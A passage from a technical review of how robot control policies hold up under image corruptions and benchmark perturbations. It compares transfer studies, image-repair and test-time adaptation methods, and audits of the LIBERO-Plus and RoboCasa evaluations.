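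Results for individual pairs of corruptions varied widely around the average. Training on flying pixels raised success under Gaussian noise from 37.3% to 84.0%, which is 95% of the gain from training on Gaussian noise itself. Both corruptions alter depth values all over the image. Training on the vine made the policy worse than the clean-trained one under all three other corruptions, though the difference for missing patches is too small to mean much. A developer who tested only one of these pairs could conclude either that augmentation transfers almost perfectly or that it does harm.

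Transfer also depends on direction. Training on missing patches gave 71% of the attainable gain under Gaussian noise, but training on Gaussian noise gave only 20% of the attainable gain under missing patches. This may be because a policy that can handle missing patches must rely on many pixels at once, which also averages out noise, while a policy trained only on noise never learns to act without part of the image. The overlap score of Laugros and colleagues averages the two directions, so it would not show this difference.

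*It's Not Just More Demos* reports a similar pattern for plain behaviour cloning. The researchers took a policy for a simulated arm that stacks one cube on another and fine-tuned it separately on 30 examples of each of four kinds of visual change: surface colours, lighting, distracting objects and a cloth under the cubes. Each fine-tuned policy improved mainly on the kind of change it was trained on, and each still failed completely in at least one of the 22 test conditions.

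### Changing the network instead of the training images

Kirdwichai and colleagues' REDACT is a student with a different image network. This network divides the depth image into 24 cells and uses each cell to predict the same summary of the whole image. A filter drops a cell if the distance between its prediction and the median of the others exceeds the 99th percentile of those distances in clean runs.

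| Version of REDACT | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Missing patches | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 91.2% | 93.0% | 47.6% | 65.7% |
| Same policy, filter switched off | 89.9% | 93.8% | 40.0% | 39.0% |
| Without feature normalisation | 88.5% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 38.3% |
| With the ordinary network | 32.2% | 61.8% | 5.5% | 55.5% |
| Also trained on missing patches | 75.3% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 62.4% |
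| Also trained on the vine | 94.0% | 94.3% | 48.4% | 96.2% |

Trained only on clean data, REDACT averaged 74% over the four corruptions, twice the 37% that the ordinary students scored on corruptions new to them. On flying pixels and Gaussian noise, it also beat the ordinary students that had trained on those corruptions. Those students were the ceiling policies for the first table, so REDACT, a different network, exceeded the ceiling on these two corruptions.

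The filter accounts for only part of this. It raises success under the vine from 39.0% to 65.7% but makes almost no difference to noise. Gaussian noise disturbs all the cells, including the median that serves as the reference, and the number of rejected cells separates noisy frames from clean ones no better than chance. Most of the robustness to noise comes from the deeper image network. That network has about 1.5 million parameters, compared with about 8 million in the ordinary one, so its size doesn't explain the robustness. Robustness to missing patches depends heavily on a normalisation step that keeps the network's internal features on a steady scale.

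REDACT's training also hid random cells from the policy, so the "clean" training could have included something like a covered view. This is unlikely to explain the results, because in an ablation without the hidden cells, success was about the same as before, at 48.6% under missing patches and 63.9% under the vine. But in a fifth test, which placed unfamiliar pillars beside the hurdles, training without the hidden cells reduced success from 63.8% to 5.1%.

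The confidence intervals come from repeated tests of fixed policies, so they don't show how much the results would differ after a second training run. The researchers also measured the value of each component on the same four corruptions. If those results guided the design, the corruptions were not fully held out.

Training on a corruption still helped where REDACT was weak. But training on missing patches lowered REDACT's success under flying pixels from 91.2% to 75.3%, while training on the vine did not lower it. With the ordinary network, training on the vine lowered success under flying pixels and training on missing patches did not. So whether training on one corruption hurts success under another depends on the network as well as on the two corruptions.

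### New versions of familiar changes

The main held-out test in *It's Not Just More Demos* requires less transfer than a new corruption family does. The researchers started with two policies trained by behaviour cloning on clean demonstrations, one for stacking cubes and one for passing a cube between two arms. They wanted to repair both with as few extra examples as possible, in these steps:

1. Render each recorded scene twice, once clean and once with a visual change.
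2. Compute the policy's action for both images, and measure the average distance between the two actions after putting all their dimensions on a common scale. This is the "action drift".
3. Choose a few examples with high drift that change the policy's actions in different ways.
4. Fine-tune the policy on these examples, with the expert's original actions as the correct answers.

The second step needs no closed-loop runs. A good policy should have almost no drift, because the correct action is the same for both images. Over the 22 test conditions, the rank correlation between drift and failure rate was 0.95 for stacking and 0.88 for passing. By contrast, Cowling found that error on recordings can rank policies wrongly, but ranking conditions for one policy, as here, may be easier. According to the paper, drift can miss failures that build up slowly.

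The held-out conditions used new colours, shadow angles, and distractor shapes and positions, but these came from the same families as the training examples, so only the parameter values were new.

| Task | Repair examples | Success, seen conditions | Success, held-out conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | None | 30% | 2% |
| Passing a cube | 20 random | 56% | 11% |
| Passing a cube | 20 chosen by drift and variety | 96% | 57% |
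| Passing a cube | 500 random | 100% | 90% |
| Stacking cubes | None | 32% | 4% |
| Stacking cubes | 30 random | 60% | 42% |
| Stacking cubes | 30 chosen by drift and variety | 76% | 48% |
| Stacking cubes | 500 random | 89% | 57% |

Most of the repair transferred if we measure it by the gain over the unrepaired policy. For passing, the chosen examples added 66 points on seen conditions and 55 on held-out ones. For stacking, they added 44 points on both. The fall from 96% to 57% between seen and held-out conditions makes transfer look weaker because the two sets were not matched for difficulty. The held-out conditions were harder, and the unrepaired policy also did far worse on them.

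No policy was trained on the held-out conditions, so there is also no upper reference point for performance on them. Policies with 500 random examples reached 90% and 57%, so at least those scores were attainable. Choosing examples carefully had a clear advantage over random choice for passing but only a small one for stacking, 6 points on held-out conditions. These figures are averages over three training runs, with no claim of statistical significance.

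### Repairing the image before the policy uses it

An engineer can try to clean corrupted images before they reach the policy, instead of making the policy tolerate them. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair network placed in front of a fixed controller for eight simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and running. The repair network learned from pairs of clean and corrupted frames. The controller learned by reinforcement, so the simulated results are only indirect evidence about imitation policies.

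For each frame, the repair network selects one of nine decoders. The decoder predicts a colour correction and a mask around the robot and any objects that matter for the task. The system then replaces everything outside the mask with a constant background. Training covered rain, snow, haze, motion blur, Gaussian noise, low light, JPEG compression, and some changes of colour and background.

When the seven corruptions took turns at random within an episode, the controller's average return was 562 without repair and 730 with it. On clean images it was 769, so the repair recovered 81% of the loss. Fang and colleagues then tested six families that were absent from training. In the table, the closest training change is a judgement from the descriptions of the corruptions, and the last column is relative to the clean return:

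| Held-out family | Closest training change | Return with repair | Return retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | Gaussian noise | 744 | 97% |
| Frost | Snow | 744 | 97% |
| Shadow | Low light | 743 | 97% |
| Colour saturation | Colour shifts | 738 | 96% |
| Covered patch | None obvious | 646 | 84% |
| Defocus blur | Motion blur | 536 | 70% |

The study gives no results for the same six families without repair, so it is unclear how much the repair contributed to these high figures. When a single training corruption lasted the whole episode, the unrepaired controller retained 77% of its clean return on average. The repair may therefore have contributed nothing under defocus blur, and perhaps only a little under the covered patch. It probably helped with shot noise, since the unrepaired controller retained only 77% under the similar Gaussian noise.

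The poor result for defocus blur also doesn't show that transfer failed, because the repair did little for motion blur, which was a training corruption, raising the return only from 557 to 569. Either the repair network is bad at blur in general, or blur removes too much detail from these small images, which are 84 pixels wide. Training a repair network on defocus blur would help to distinguish these explanations. The average also combines tasks with very different results. Under defocus blur, the controller kept 98% of its clean return when swinging up a pole and 27% when making a one-legged robot hop.

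Another uncertainty is that some of the rise from 562 to 730 may come from removing an unfamiliar background, not from undoing the corruption. The controller had trained on images with the background removed, while the unrepaired frames apparently still contained it. A comparison with four general image restorers, which trained on the same pairs of frames but returned full images, fits this explanation. On the seven tasks that both comparisons share, the controller averaged 544 on the corrupted frames, at most 488 on the restorers' output, and 730 with the purpose-built network. Cleaning up the image therefore does not necessarily improve control.

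A smaller experiment avoids the background problem and does use an imitation policy. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the model π0.5 on 193 demonstrations with a real arm and gave it repaired full frames. The repair raised success from 3 to 35 of 40 trials under artificial motion blur, and from 0 to 33 of 40 in a darkened room with added noise. The repair network had trained only on artificially darkened images, so the room was a new version of a corruption it had trained on. Under some other corruptions the policy did well without repair. For example, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with artificial low light.

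### Corruption that begins partway through the task

Lee and colleagues let the policy adapt while it runs. They tested two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7, on ten long LIBERO tasks with five image corruptions from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. Each corruption began at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through a clean run and lasted until the end. Neither model had trained on the corruptions before the test.

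The method, called SALT, uses the overlap between successive action chunks. The part of a chunk that the robot doesn't use covers the same moments as the start of the next chunk. If the camera image deteriorates between the two predictions, the unused part still contains the plan made from the last clean image. SALT then proceeds as follows:

1. A detector compares successive images and starts the adaptation when they change more than they did in 20 clean runs.
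2. The method adjusts a small set of weights in five steps, so that the prediction from the corrupted image moves towards the old plan.
3. The policy predicts the chunk again with the new weights, and the robot executes the first part.
4. The policy keeps the new weights, and the unused part of the new chunk becomes the next target.

| Corruption | SmolVLA, fixed | SmolVLA, adapted | GR00T, fixed | GR00T, adapted |
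|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 63.0% | 68.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Zoom blur | 29.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.5% | 58.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| Fog | 46.0% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Average | 43.9% | 53.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Clean | 71.5% | 70.5% | 81.5% | 82.0% |

Success retained rose from 0.61 to 0.75 for SmolVLA and from 0.72 to 0.80 for GR00T. The gains depend on the plan matching both the episode and its timing. Shifting the target by only four actions reduced SmolVLA's success to about the level of the fixed policy, and a plan from another episode did not help either. Repeated updates also mattered, since a single update raised SmolVLA's average only to 45.5%.

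Adaptation barely changed success when the corruption was present from the first prediction, because no clean plan existed. The result is therefore evidence that adaptation helps when a camera fails during a task, but not when the camera was dirty from the start. A benchmark would miss this benefit if it corrupted whole episodes, and would overstate it if it always began with clean images.

The gain could also come from keeping to the old plan, without any better use of the corrupted images. BID, one of the comparison methods, tests part of this explanation by leaving the weights unchanged and selecting new chunks that agree with the unused actions. It reached 46.0% with SmolVLA and 63.1% with GR00T, achieving 23% and 60% of the respective gains from SALT. Continuity alone therefore explains much of the improvement for GR00T. But the weight changes seem to do more than preserve one plan.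 In a separate check on SmolVLA, earlier updates also moved its predictions on later corrupted images closer to what it would have predicted from clean ones.

### Several changes at once

These tests mostly change one thing at a time, but a camera can be both dirty and badly lit. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) changed up to three conditions at once for simulated cars. The driving policies learned through a form of behaviour cloning that used regression to predict the steering and throttle for each image. The conditions were the scene, season, weather, time of day and type of traffic. Not all of these are strictly corruptions, since a city street requires different steering from a country road.

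The clearest results come from one policy that trained only on country roads in dry summer daylight, with cars as the other traffic. Its success under those conditions was 100%. If each change independently removed a fixed share of the successes, multiplying the single results would predict the combined ones:

| Change from training | Measured success | Predicted from single changes |
|---|---|---|
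| Night | 92.1% | – |
| Animals instead of cars | 97.3% | – |
| City | 60.6% | – |
| Night and animals | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| City and animals | 63.6% | 59.0% |
| City and night | 84.8% | 55.8% |
| City, night and animals | 86.0% | 54.3% |

The prediction is close in two cases and badly wrong in the other two. The policy drove much better in cities at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may bring out useful edges. Another possible explanation is that the daytime recordings contain harder streets. The simulator builds its scenes from real recordings, so the day and night tests probably used different streets. The two dry daytime city tests gave 60.6% and 63.6%, while every other city test of this policy gave between 80.7% and 86.0%. If the daytime streets were harder, the table shows little about how night and city interact.

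Other combinations did more harm than their parts. Averaged over several policies, changing from day to night lowered success by 31%, but changing both from day to night and from spring to summer lowered it by 81%. These averages are less reliable than results from a single policy, because policies with different training conditions contribute to different averages.

The number of changes also doesn't reliably predict how well a policy will do. The success rate of a policy with an image network trained from scratch fell from 63% with one change to 56% with two and 49% with three. The three policies that used features from large pretrained image models succeeded between 82% and 90% of the time, and each did better with three changes than with two. The pretrained models were presumably trained on many pictures of cities, snow and night, so these conditions were new only to the part of the policy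 trained to drive.

*It's Not Just More Demos* also shows, in its cube tasks, that average success under single changes can overestimate or underestimate success under combinations. Before repair, the stacking policy averaged 42% under single changes and 3% under combinations. The policy for passing a cube averaged 27% under single changes and 39% under combinations, even though five of the six combinations included a change of surface colours, which alone left only 9% success. This is possibly because the cloth in every combination hid part of the recoloured table. Repair with 20 chosen examples then raised success under combinations to 99%, but the pool of examples apparently included the combinations, so this doesn't show that a policy can learn single changes and then handle them in combination.

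Single-factor tests therefore don't reliably predict performance under combined changes, or even give a worst case or a best case. A claim about performance in rain at night, for example, has to be tested with both conditions present.

### What was new, and what else could explain the results

"Held out" has a different meaning in each study, and each design leaves a different explanation open:

| Experiment | How the policy learned | What was new in the test | Comparison that is missing |
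|---|---|---|---|
| Legged robot | Copied a teacher that had learned by reinforcement | Corruption family | Repeated training runs |
| Image repair in simulation | By reinforcement, with a separately trained repair network | Corruption family, often with a close relative in training | The same tests without repair |
| Cube tasks | By behaviour cloning | Parameter values within known families | Seen and held-out conditions of equal difficulty |
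| Corruption during a task | From demonstrations, with updates during the episode | Corruption family and start time | A policy trained on the corruptions |
| Driving | By behaviour cloning | Driving conditions and their combinations | The same streets in every condition |

Resemblance between corruptions accounts for much of the pattern. Transfer was strong between flying pixels and Gaussian noise, and repaired images gave good control under shot noise after training on Gaussian noise. Transfer from the vine to the other depth corruptions was weak or negative. But none of the five studies measured resemblance, for instance with the Minimal Sample Distance of Mintun and colleagues, so this explanation depends on how similar the corruptions sound. Resemblance also can't explain why REDACT succeeded under noise after clean training. That success can't come from augmentation and most likely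 comes from the network's design.

All five studies disturb what a camera sees, so they don't show whether training on late commands would prepare a policy for skipped ones, or whether robustness to image noise helps when a joint sensor drifts. Comparable experiments on language-model agents are hard to find. One could train an agent on expert trajectories that include time-outs and empty search results, then test it on tools that return outdated records or put values in the wrong fields. The training might not help at all if the agent learned to retry after visible errors, such as most time-outs, because an outdated record looks like a normal answer.

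## Simulation benchmarks of perturbed tasks, and audits of them

Each of these experiments used its own disturbances, which makes their scores hard to compare. A simulation benchmark gives every policy the same set of disturbed tasks. It can also include changes that the five studies left out, such as reworded instructions and new starting positions for the robot. Programs generate thousands of these tasks, so people don't look at each one. A 2026 audit found that most tasks in one popular benchmark contained an unintended second disturbance.

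### From MAGICAL to LIBERO-Plus

The MAGICAL benchmark (Toyer et al., 2020) trains a policy on demonstrations from one version of a task, then tests it on versions with a different layout, colour, shape or dynamics. Labyrinth separates training from testing more strictly, with an automatic check for repeated mazes.

THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) automatically generates perturbed versions of manipulation tasks for a simulated arm. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-Plus* that it covers object layout, backgrounds, lighting and camera position, but not the robot's starting position, the instructions or image noise. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark covers all seven.

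LIBERO-Plus builds on LIBERO, which has 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Standard LIBERO no longer separates good models well. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong et al., 2026) reports an average score of 97.2%. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao et al., 2026) reports 98.8%, although the four suite scores in its table average 97.9%. This 0.9-point discrepancy is larger than the gap between many competing models.

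Fei and colleagues disturb the 40 tasks in these ways:

| Factor | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance up to twice the original, position around the scene, or a tilt of 2 to 10 degrees | 1,599 |
| Robot start | The arm's initial joint angles | 1,550 |
| Instructions | A language model adds chatter, describes objects indirectly or complicates the reasoning | 1,537 |
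| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor or table | 1,076 |
| Image noise | Motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur or fog | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new place | 1,525 |

Two of these factors, the arm's starting position and the target's location, are not purely corruptions. Changing either one makes the demonstrated actions incorrect, so the policy has to produce new actions, and one that only ignores irrelevant changes would fail.

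The benchmark began with 500 candidate variants for each combination of suite and factor, or 14,000 in total. Fei and colleagues ran several common models on them, removed those that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the types of change within each factor. This left 10,030 variants.

They then sorted the variants into five difficulty levels using four models: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA. A variant is at level 1 if all four models solved it, level 2 if three did, and so on up to level 5 if none did. The levels are useful for testing other models, but the original four's results are partly circular, because their average success rates at the five levels are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% by definition. The levels also don't measure the severity of a perturbation, such as the amount of blur or tilt. A hard task with mild blur can be at level 5, and so can a variant that no policy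 could solve.

### The original scores

The scores in the table are percentages from the 2025 paper. None of these models trained on the benchmark's disturbed scenes.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| Robot start | 31.9 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 46.2 |
| Instructions | 79.5 | 70.5 | 58.8 | 69.6 |
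| Lighting | 88.7 | 76.8 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| Background | 93.3 | 93.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 49.9 | 79.0 | 21.2 |
| Layout | 74.2 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 31.9 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 |
| Standard LIBERO | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |

All four models score within three points of one another on standard LIBERO, but their LIBERO-Plus averages differ by up to 27 points. Their ranking also depends on the type of perturbation. UniVLA is the best of the four when the arm starts in a different position and the worst when the camera moves.

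The camera factor moves only the fixed external camera, so a wrist camera still gives the policy an undisturbed view. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT reduced success under camera changes from 56.4% to 10.4%. In a separate test, Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with black frames, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes. With both views black, success was close to zero. Some of the robustness in the table therefore comes from the wrist camera, which would not help if a fault affected both cameras.

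### Memorised movements

A high score under reworded instructions can mean that the policy understands language well or that it doesn't use the instruction. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its success rate dropped substantially only on the Long suite. They also changed the goal, for example by asking for butter instead of alphabet soup when both were on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the cases they examined, the arm carried out the original task.

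This is a mismatch test like those described earlier, and it casts doubt on the language scores that seemed to show robustness. In the original training data, a scene from the Object suite apparently identifies the task well enough that the policy doesn't need the instruction. The result doesn't show that the policy would ignore instructions if its training data had required them.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects, initial states, instructions and surroundings in LIBERO tasks. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO fell to zero in its general setting. They made the same grasping movements even when an irrelevant item replaced the target, and nonsense instructions didn't change their output. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised action sequences and layouts.

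The butter test shows why success on standard LIBERO is weak evidence that a policy looks for the named object, though it doesn't measure robustness to corruption because it changes the task itself. LIBERO-Plus provides similar evidence. Adding extra objects reduced several models' success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it sharply.

Newer models seem to depend less on fixed movements. A memorised sequence of relative movements should end in the wrong place if the arm starts elsewhere. π0 succeeded in only 6.0% of the variants where the arm started elsewhere, while two models from 2026 succeeded in about 61%.

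### Which factors were still held out

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one of those two, a version of ABot-M0, on standard LIBERO. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard episodes (96.75%) and, without further training, in 8,027 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants (80.03%). Variants that change the camera or the robot's starting state make up 31% of the total but account for 58% of the failures.

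The other is La-JEPA, a compact policy introduced in *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Its control network was trained only on LIBERO demonstrations, using features from a pretrained video encoder. The table compares both models with OpenVLA-OFT before and after Fei and colleagues trained it on more than 20,000 recordings from newly generated disturbed scenes. The "before" model differs slightly from the one above because it was trained on all four suites together.

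| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT, standard data | OpenVLA-OFT, disturbed data | ABot-M0, standard data | La-JEPA (largest), standard data with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 86.4 |
| Robot start | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Instructions | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 92.1 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 74.9 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 94.6 |
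| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 84.1 |

Fei and colleagues describe the gain from disturbed data as robustness to unseen variations, but the model had trained on every factor the benchmark varies except the robot's starting state. For most of the benchmark, only the parameter values were held out. The test textures did not overlap with the training textures, the noise had different parameters, and the camera angles differed by 5 degrees.

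Varying the robot's start is therefore a rough test of transfer to a factor not covered in training. Success under these variations rose by 8.6 points, compared with 37.2 points under camera changes, which the training covered. Even the 8.6-point gain may come partly from additional training on LIBERO tasks. The final success rate of 30.3% is no better than the 31.9% of the OpenVLA-OFT models trained on each suite separately.

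The way Fei and colleagues made the training data probably explains the gap. They replayed recorded actions in the altered scenes and kept the successful runs. Replaying works when only the wallpaper changes, but usually not when the arm starts in a different position. The layout training data included extra objects but not moved targets, because automatically generated recordings of moved targets were unreliable.

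La-JEPA was trained on demonstrations from standard LIBERO, but Clémente and colleagues altered the training images with Gaussian blur, motion blur and fog, three of LIBERO-Plus's five kinds of noise. They also changed brightness and colour and rotated the view by up to 4 degrees. When they trained the smallest version without these alterations, its LIBERO-Plus score fell from 79.5% to 66.5%, while its standard LIBERO score fell only from 97.9% to 95.6%. Much of its robustness therefore came from training on corruptions similar to those in the test.

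Clémente and colleagues also compared several design choices by their LIBERO-Plus scores, so the benchmark was not held out when they chose the settings. This probably affected the final score much less than the altered images did.

Training data can greatly affect scores on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The benchmark's randomised scenes contain clutter and new textures. A model called Fast-WAM succeeded in 1.9% of them after training on clean demonstrations and 91.8% after training on clean and randomised ones. The largest La-JEPA model tested with both training sets scored 32.1% and 92.7%. The combined training set was about ten times larger, so randomisation may not explain the whole gain. The scores above 90% alone do not show which model coped better with randomised scenes before training on them.

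### Extra text in the instructions

Clémente and colleagues found that the released LIBERO-Plus evaluator takes each instruction from the variant's file name, which also contains the disturbance's settings. A policy facing a lighting change therefore received the usual instruction about picking up a black bowl, followed by "light 1". Instructions for camera variants included a string of numbers.

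The instructions were slightly garbled in all 8,493 variants outside the language factor, so a test of lighting, for example, also tested the effect of garbled text. The Flex-π model's developers had earlier tried to fix this by taking instructions from the task-description files. But only 2,351 of those instructions matched the training text exactly, so most variants still contained an unintended paraphrase.

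Clémente and colleagues restored the training instruction in all 8,493 cases, left the deliberately reworded instructions alone, and ran released models under one set of rules:

| Policy | Robot data beyond the LIBERO demonstrations | Released instructions | Corrected instructions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 51.5% | 70.8% | +19.3 |
| LeapBot-WA | Yes | 71.7% | 79.7% | +8.1 |
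| La-JEPA, smallest | No | 80.0% | 86.3% | +6.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | No | 80.8% | 84.9% | +4.1 |
| La-JEPA, largest | No | 84.1% | 88.0% | +3.9 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 84.3% | 85.7% | +1.4 |
| StarVLA | No | 76.7% | 77.6% | +0.9 |
| ImageWAM | No | 79.7% | 80.4% | +0.7 |
| NowWAM | No | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.0 |

These are the most comparable scores from 2026, because every model was tested with the same simulator version, time limits and instructions. The models' training images may still have differed in ways that matter, as La-JEPA's did.

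Fast-WAM scores 97.6% on standard LIBERO, so it appeared to lose 46 points under the benchmark's disturbances. About two fifths of that loss came from the stray text. NowWAM's score didn't change, which could mean either that it handles odd text well or that it makes little use of the instruction. A changed-goal test would help distinguish the two.

The affected models, La-JEPA, Cosmos Policy, LeapBot-WA and Fast-WAM, all encode instructions with frozen text encoders from the T5 family, while NowWAM, ImageWAM and StarVLA use Qwen language models. This may explain the difference, but the models also differ in many other ways.

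The correction moved the auditors' own model, La-JEPA, from behind NowWAM to first place, which is a reason to check their work. However, anyone can easily verify the central claim by printing the instructions, and the correction raised a competing model's score the most. La-JEPA leads NowWAM by 1.8 points, several times the variation between La-JEPA's three training runs, though the leading models remain close.

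The original 2025 scores may have the same fault if Fei and colleagues used the evaluator they later released. The stray text probably had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which made little use of language, but it could have lowered the scores of models that were more sensitive to wording. If ABot-M0's evaluation used the released instructions, garbled text would also explain part of its fall to 80.03%.

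The stray text may also interact with the intended disturbance. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of six factors, running each condition 2,000 times. The success rate was 97.1% on clean tasks, 85.75% with background changes alone and 57.30% with camera changes alone. Multiplying the clean rate by the fraction of success retained under each change predicts about 51% for the pair, but the measured rate was 37.7%. All 15 pairs fell below their predicted rates, by roughly 3 to 13 points, and 12 of the interactions were statistically significant in the paper's tests. Mallak and Maalouf's driving results went in both directions, so this pattern may not hold for other policies or tasks. Still, an accidental second disturbance can't safely be treated as a small constant penalty.

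### A fault in the rendered images

RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, had a fault that sounds more serious but changed its standard scores much less. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* that some episodes supplied frozen, noisy or tiled camera images without raising an error. When the software reset a scene, it created a new simulation before fully removing the old one, and the later clean-up could invalidate the memory that held the new simulation's images.

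To detect the fault, they filled that memory with a marker before each image was drawn. If most of the marker remained afterwards, the drawing had failed. In the standard evaluation of Cosmos Policy, where the policy acts without planning ahead, the fault affected 8 of 1,200 episodes (0.67%).

They then ran 200 episodes with and without a repair, on the four tasks where the fault had appeared. Successes rose from 102 to 105 with the repair. All three extra successes came from corrupted episodes, and the 192 uncorrupted episodes ended the same way in both runs. Over the full benchmark of 24 tasks, the repair would add about 0.25 points to a reported score of 67.1%.

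The size of such an error depends on how many episodes it affects and how much harm it does in each. The rendering fault made three of eight affected episodes fail, but it affected very few episodes overall. The stray text affected 85% of LIBERO-Plus. On those variants, it lowered Fast-WAM's score by about 23 points but did not lower NowWAM's.

The rendering fault was much more common when the policy planned ahead by predicting future states and their values in separate steps, affecting up to 65% of episodes. RoboCasa has no official planning evaluation, so this figure doesn't apply to any standard score. But researchers comparing planning with direct action could have blamed planning for failures caused by bad images. The fault did not occur in 40 episodes where the policy only sampled eight candidate actions.

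LIBERO removes the old simulation before it creates a new one. Liu and colleagues infer from the source code that LIBERO's scores are unaffected, but they did not run it to check.

### What an average hides

The usual LIBERO-Plus average gives every variant equal weight, so a factor's weight depends on how many of its variants remained after filtering. The filter kept 54% of the background candidates and 57% of the lighting candidates, compared with about 80% for cameras and noise. Models tend to do well on backgrounds and lighting, so the filter removed more of those variants. With equal weight for each factor, OpenVLA-OFT's original score would be 71.4% instead of 69.6%.

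The choice of factors can matter more. ABot-M0 and the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on disturbed scenes have nearly equal averages, 80.0% and 79.5%. Without the robot-start variants, their averages would be 83.6% and 88.6%. A team whose robot always starts from the same position might therefore prefer the OpenVLA-OFT model, but ABot-M0 is the better choice if the starting position varies. La-JEPA has the highest average in the table of factors but is about 19 points behind ABot-M0 on new backgrounds.

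Even the score for a single factor combines different abilities. A policy can score fairly well on layout by ignoring extra objects, even if it still reaches for the target's old position when the target has moved. Separate scores for extra objects and moved targets reveal this failure, which the headline average hides.

Part of ABot-M0's 17-point fall from standard LIBERO could also come from filtering out easy variants. If Fei and colleagues had kept all 14,000 candidates, and ABot-M0 had solved every one they removed, it would have scored 85.7% instead of 80.0%. The true figure may be lower, since they removed some candidates for balance, not because they were easy. Dividing 80.03% by 96.75% therefore doesn't give the share of success the model would retain under randomly chosen disturbances.

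The filter may also favour newer models. Removing variants that older models solved leaves a larger share of those models' failures, including some due to bad luck. New models don't have this disadvantage because they weren't used to choose the variants. Rerunning the older models on the remaining variants would remove the effect of luck, but the set would still contain more of the variants that happen to be hard for them.

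Small details of an evaluation can also shift scores. NowWAM reports 87.7% with its own longer time limits and 86.2% with the standard ones. In a newer version of the physics simulator, the bowl in one LIBERO task no longer sits properly on its dish when the scene resets. Ma and colleagues found duplicate records for 101 variants in their ABot-M0 results. Three of these variants had conflicting outcomes, but the duplicates could change the average by only 0.03 points.

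With 10,030 variants, random sampling error on the average is small, but adding variants would not reduce any of these problems. It also would not show whether the simulated score matches trials on a physical robot. Nor would it show how much of the remaining failure is avoidable, because LIBERO-Plus has no ceiling policy for each factor. The model trained on disturbed scenes is the closest to one, and its 92.8% under camera changes shows that most of those variants are solvable. For changes to the robot's starting position, the best score here is 61.4%, and it is unclear how much higher a policy could score.

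## Tests that search for the worst perturbation

LIBERO-Plus and the other benchmarks average a policy's success over a fixed list of disturbances. A tester can instead search for a disturbance that makes the policy fail, using the result of each trial to choose the next disturbance. The two methods can give very different results for the same policy.

### The average and the worst condition

Suppose the cup arm always succeeds in 99 of 100 lighting conditions and always fails in the other, when low sun shines through the window. If the conditions have equal weight, its success rate is 99% on average and 0% in the worst condition. The average is more useful if the light changes from minute to minute. But if 1,000 customers each install an arm under one randomly chosen condition that never changes, about ten will own an arm that never works.

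A fixed test of ten conditions drawn at random from the 100 has a 90% chance of missing the bad one and reporting 100% success. A test that draws a condition at random for each episode needs about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of including the bad one. A search may need far fewer if success falls gradually as the sun gets lower, because each partial drop shows which direction is worse. If the failure begins abruptly, there are no partial drops to follow, and the search may do no better than random draws.

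Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) draw N cases and average over the k worst. They use this to choose short test suites for game-playing policies, but it also works for success rates. The cup arm's average success rate over the ten worst of its 100 conditions is 90%.

A search can also exaggerate a weakness, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. So the tester should rerun the worst condition on new episodes before reporting its score.

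### Held-out attacks on image classifiers

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) combined a search with held-out corruption types. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has six attacks that developers must keep out of training: L1 (sparse pixel changes), elastic warping, JPEG artefacts, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). For each image, the search adjusts the details of the corruption to cause a wrong classification. Random versions of the new attacks had little effect, and light snow arranged by the search did more harm than heavy random snow.

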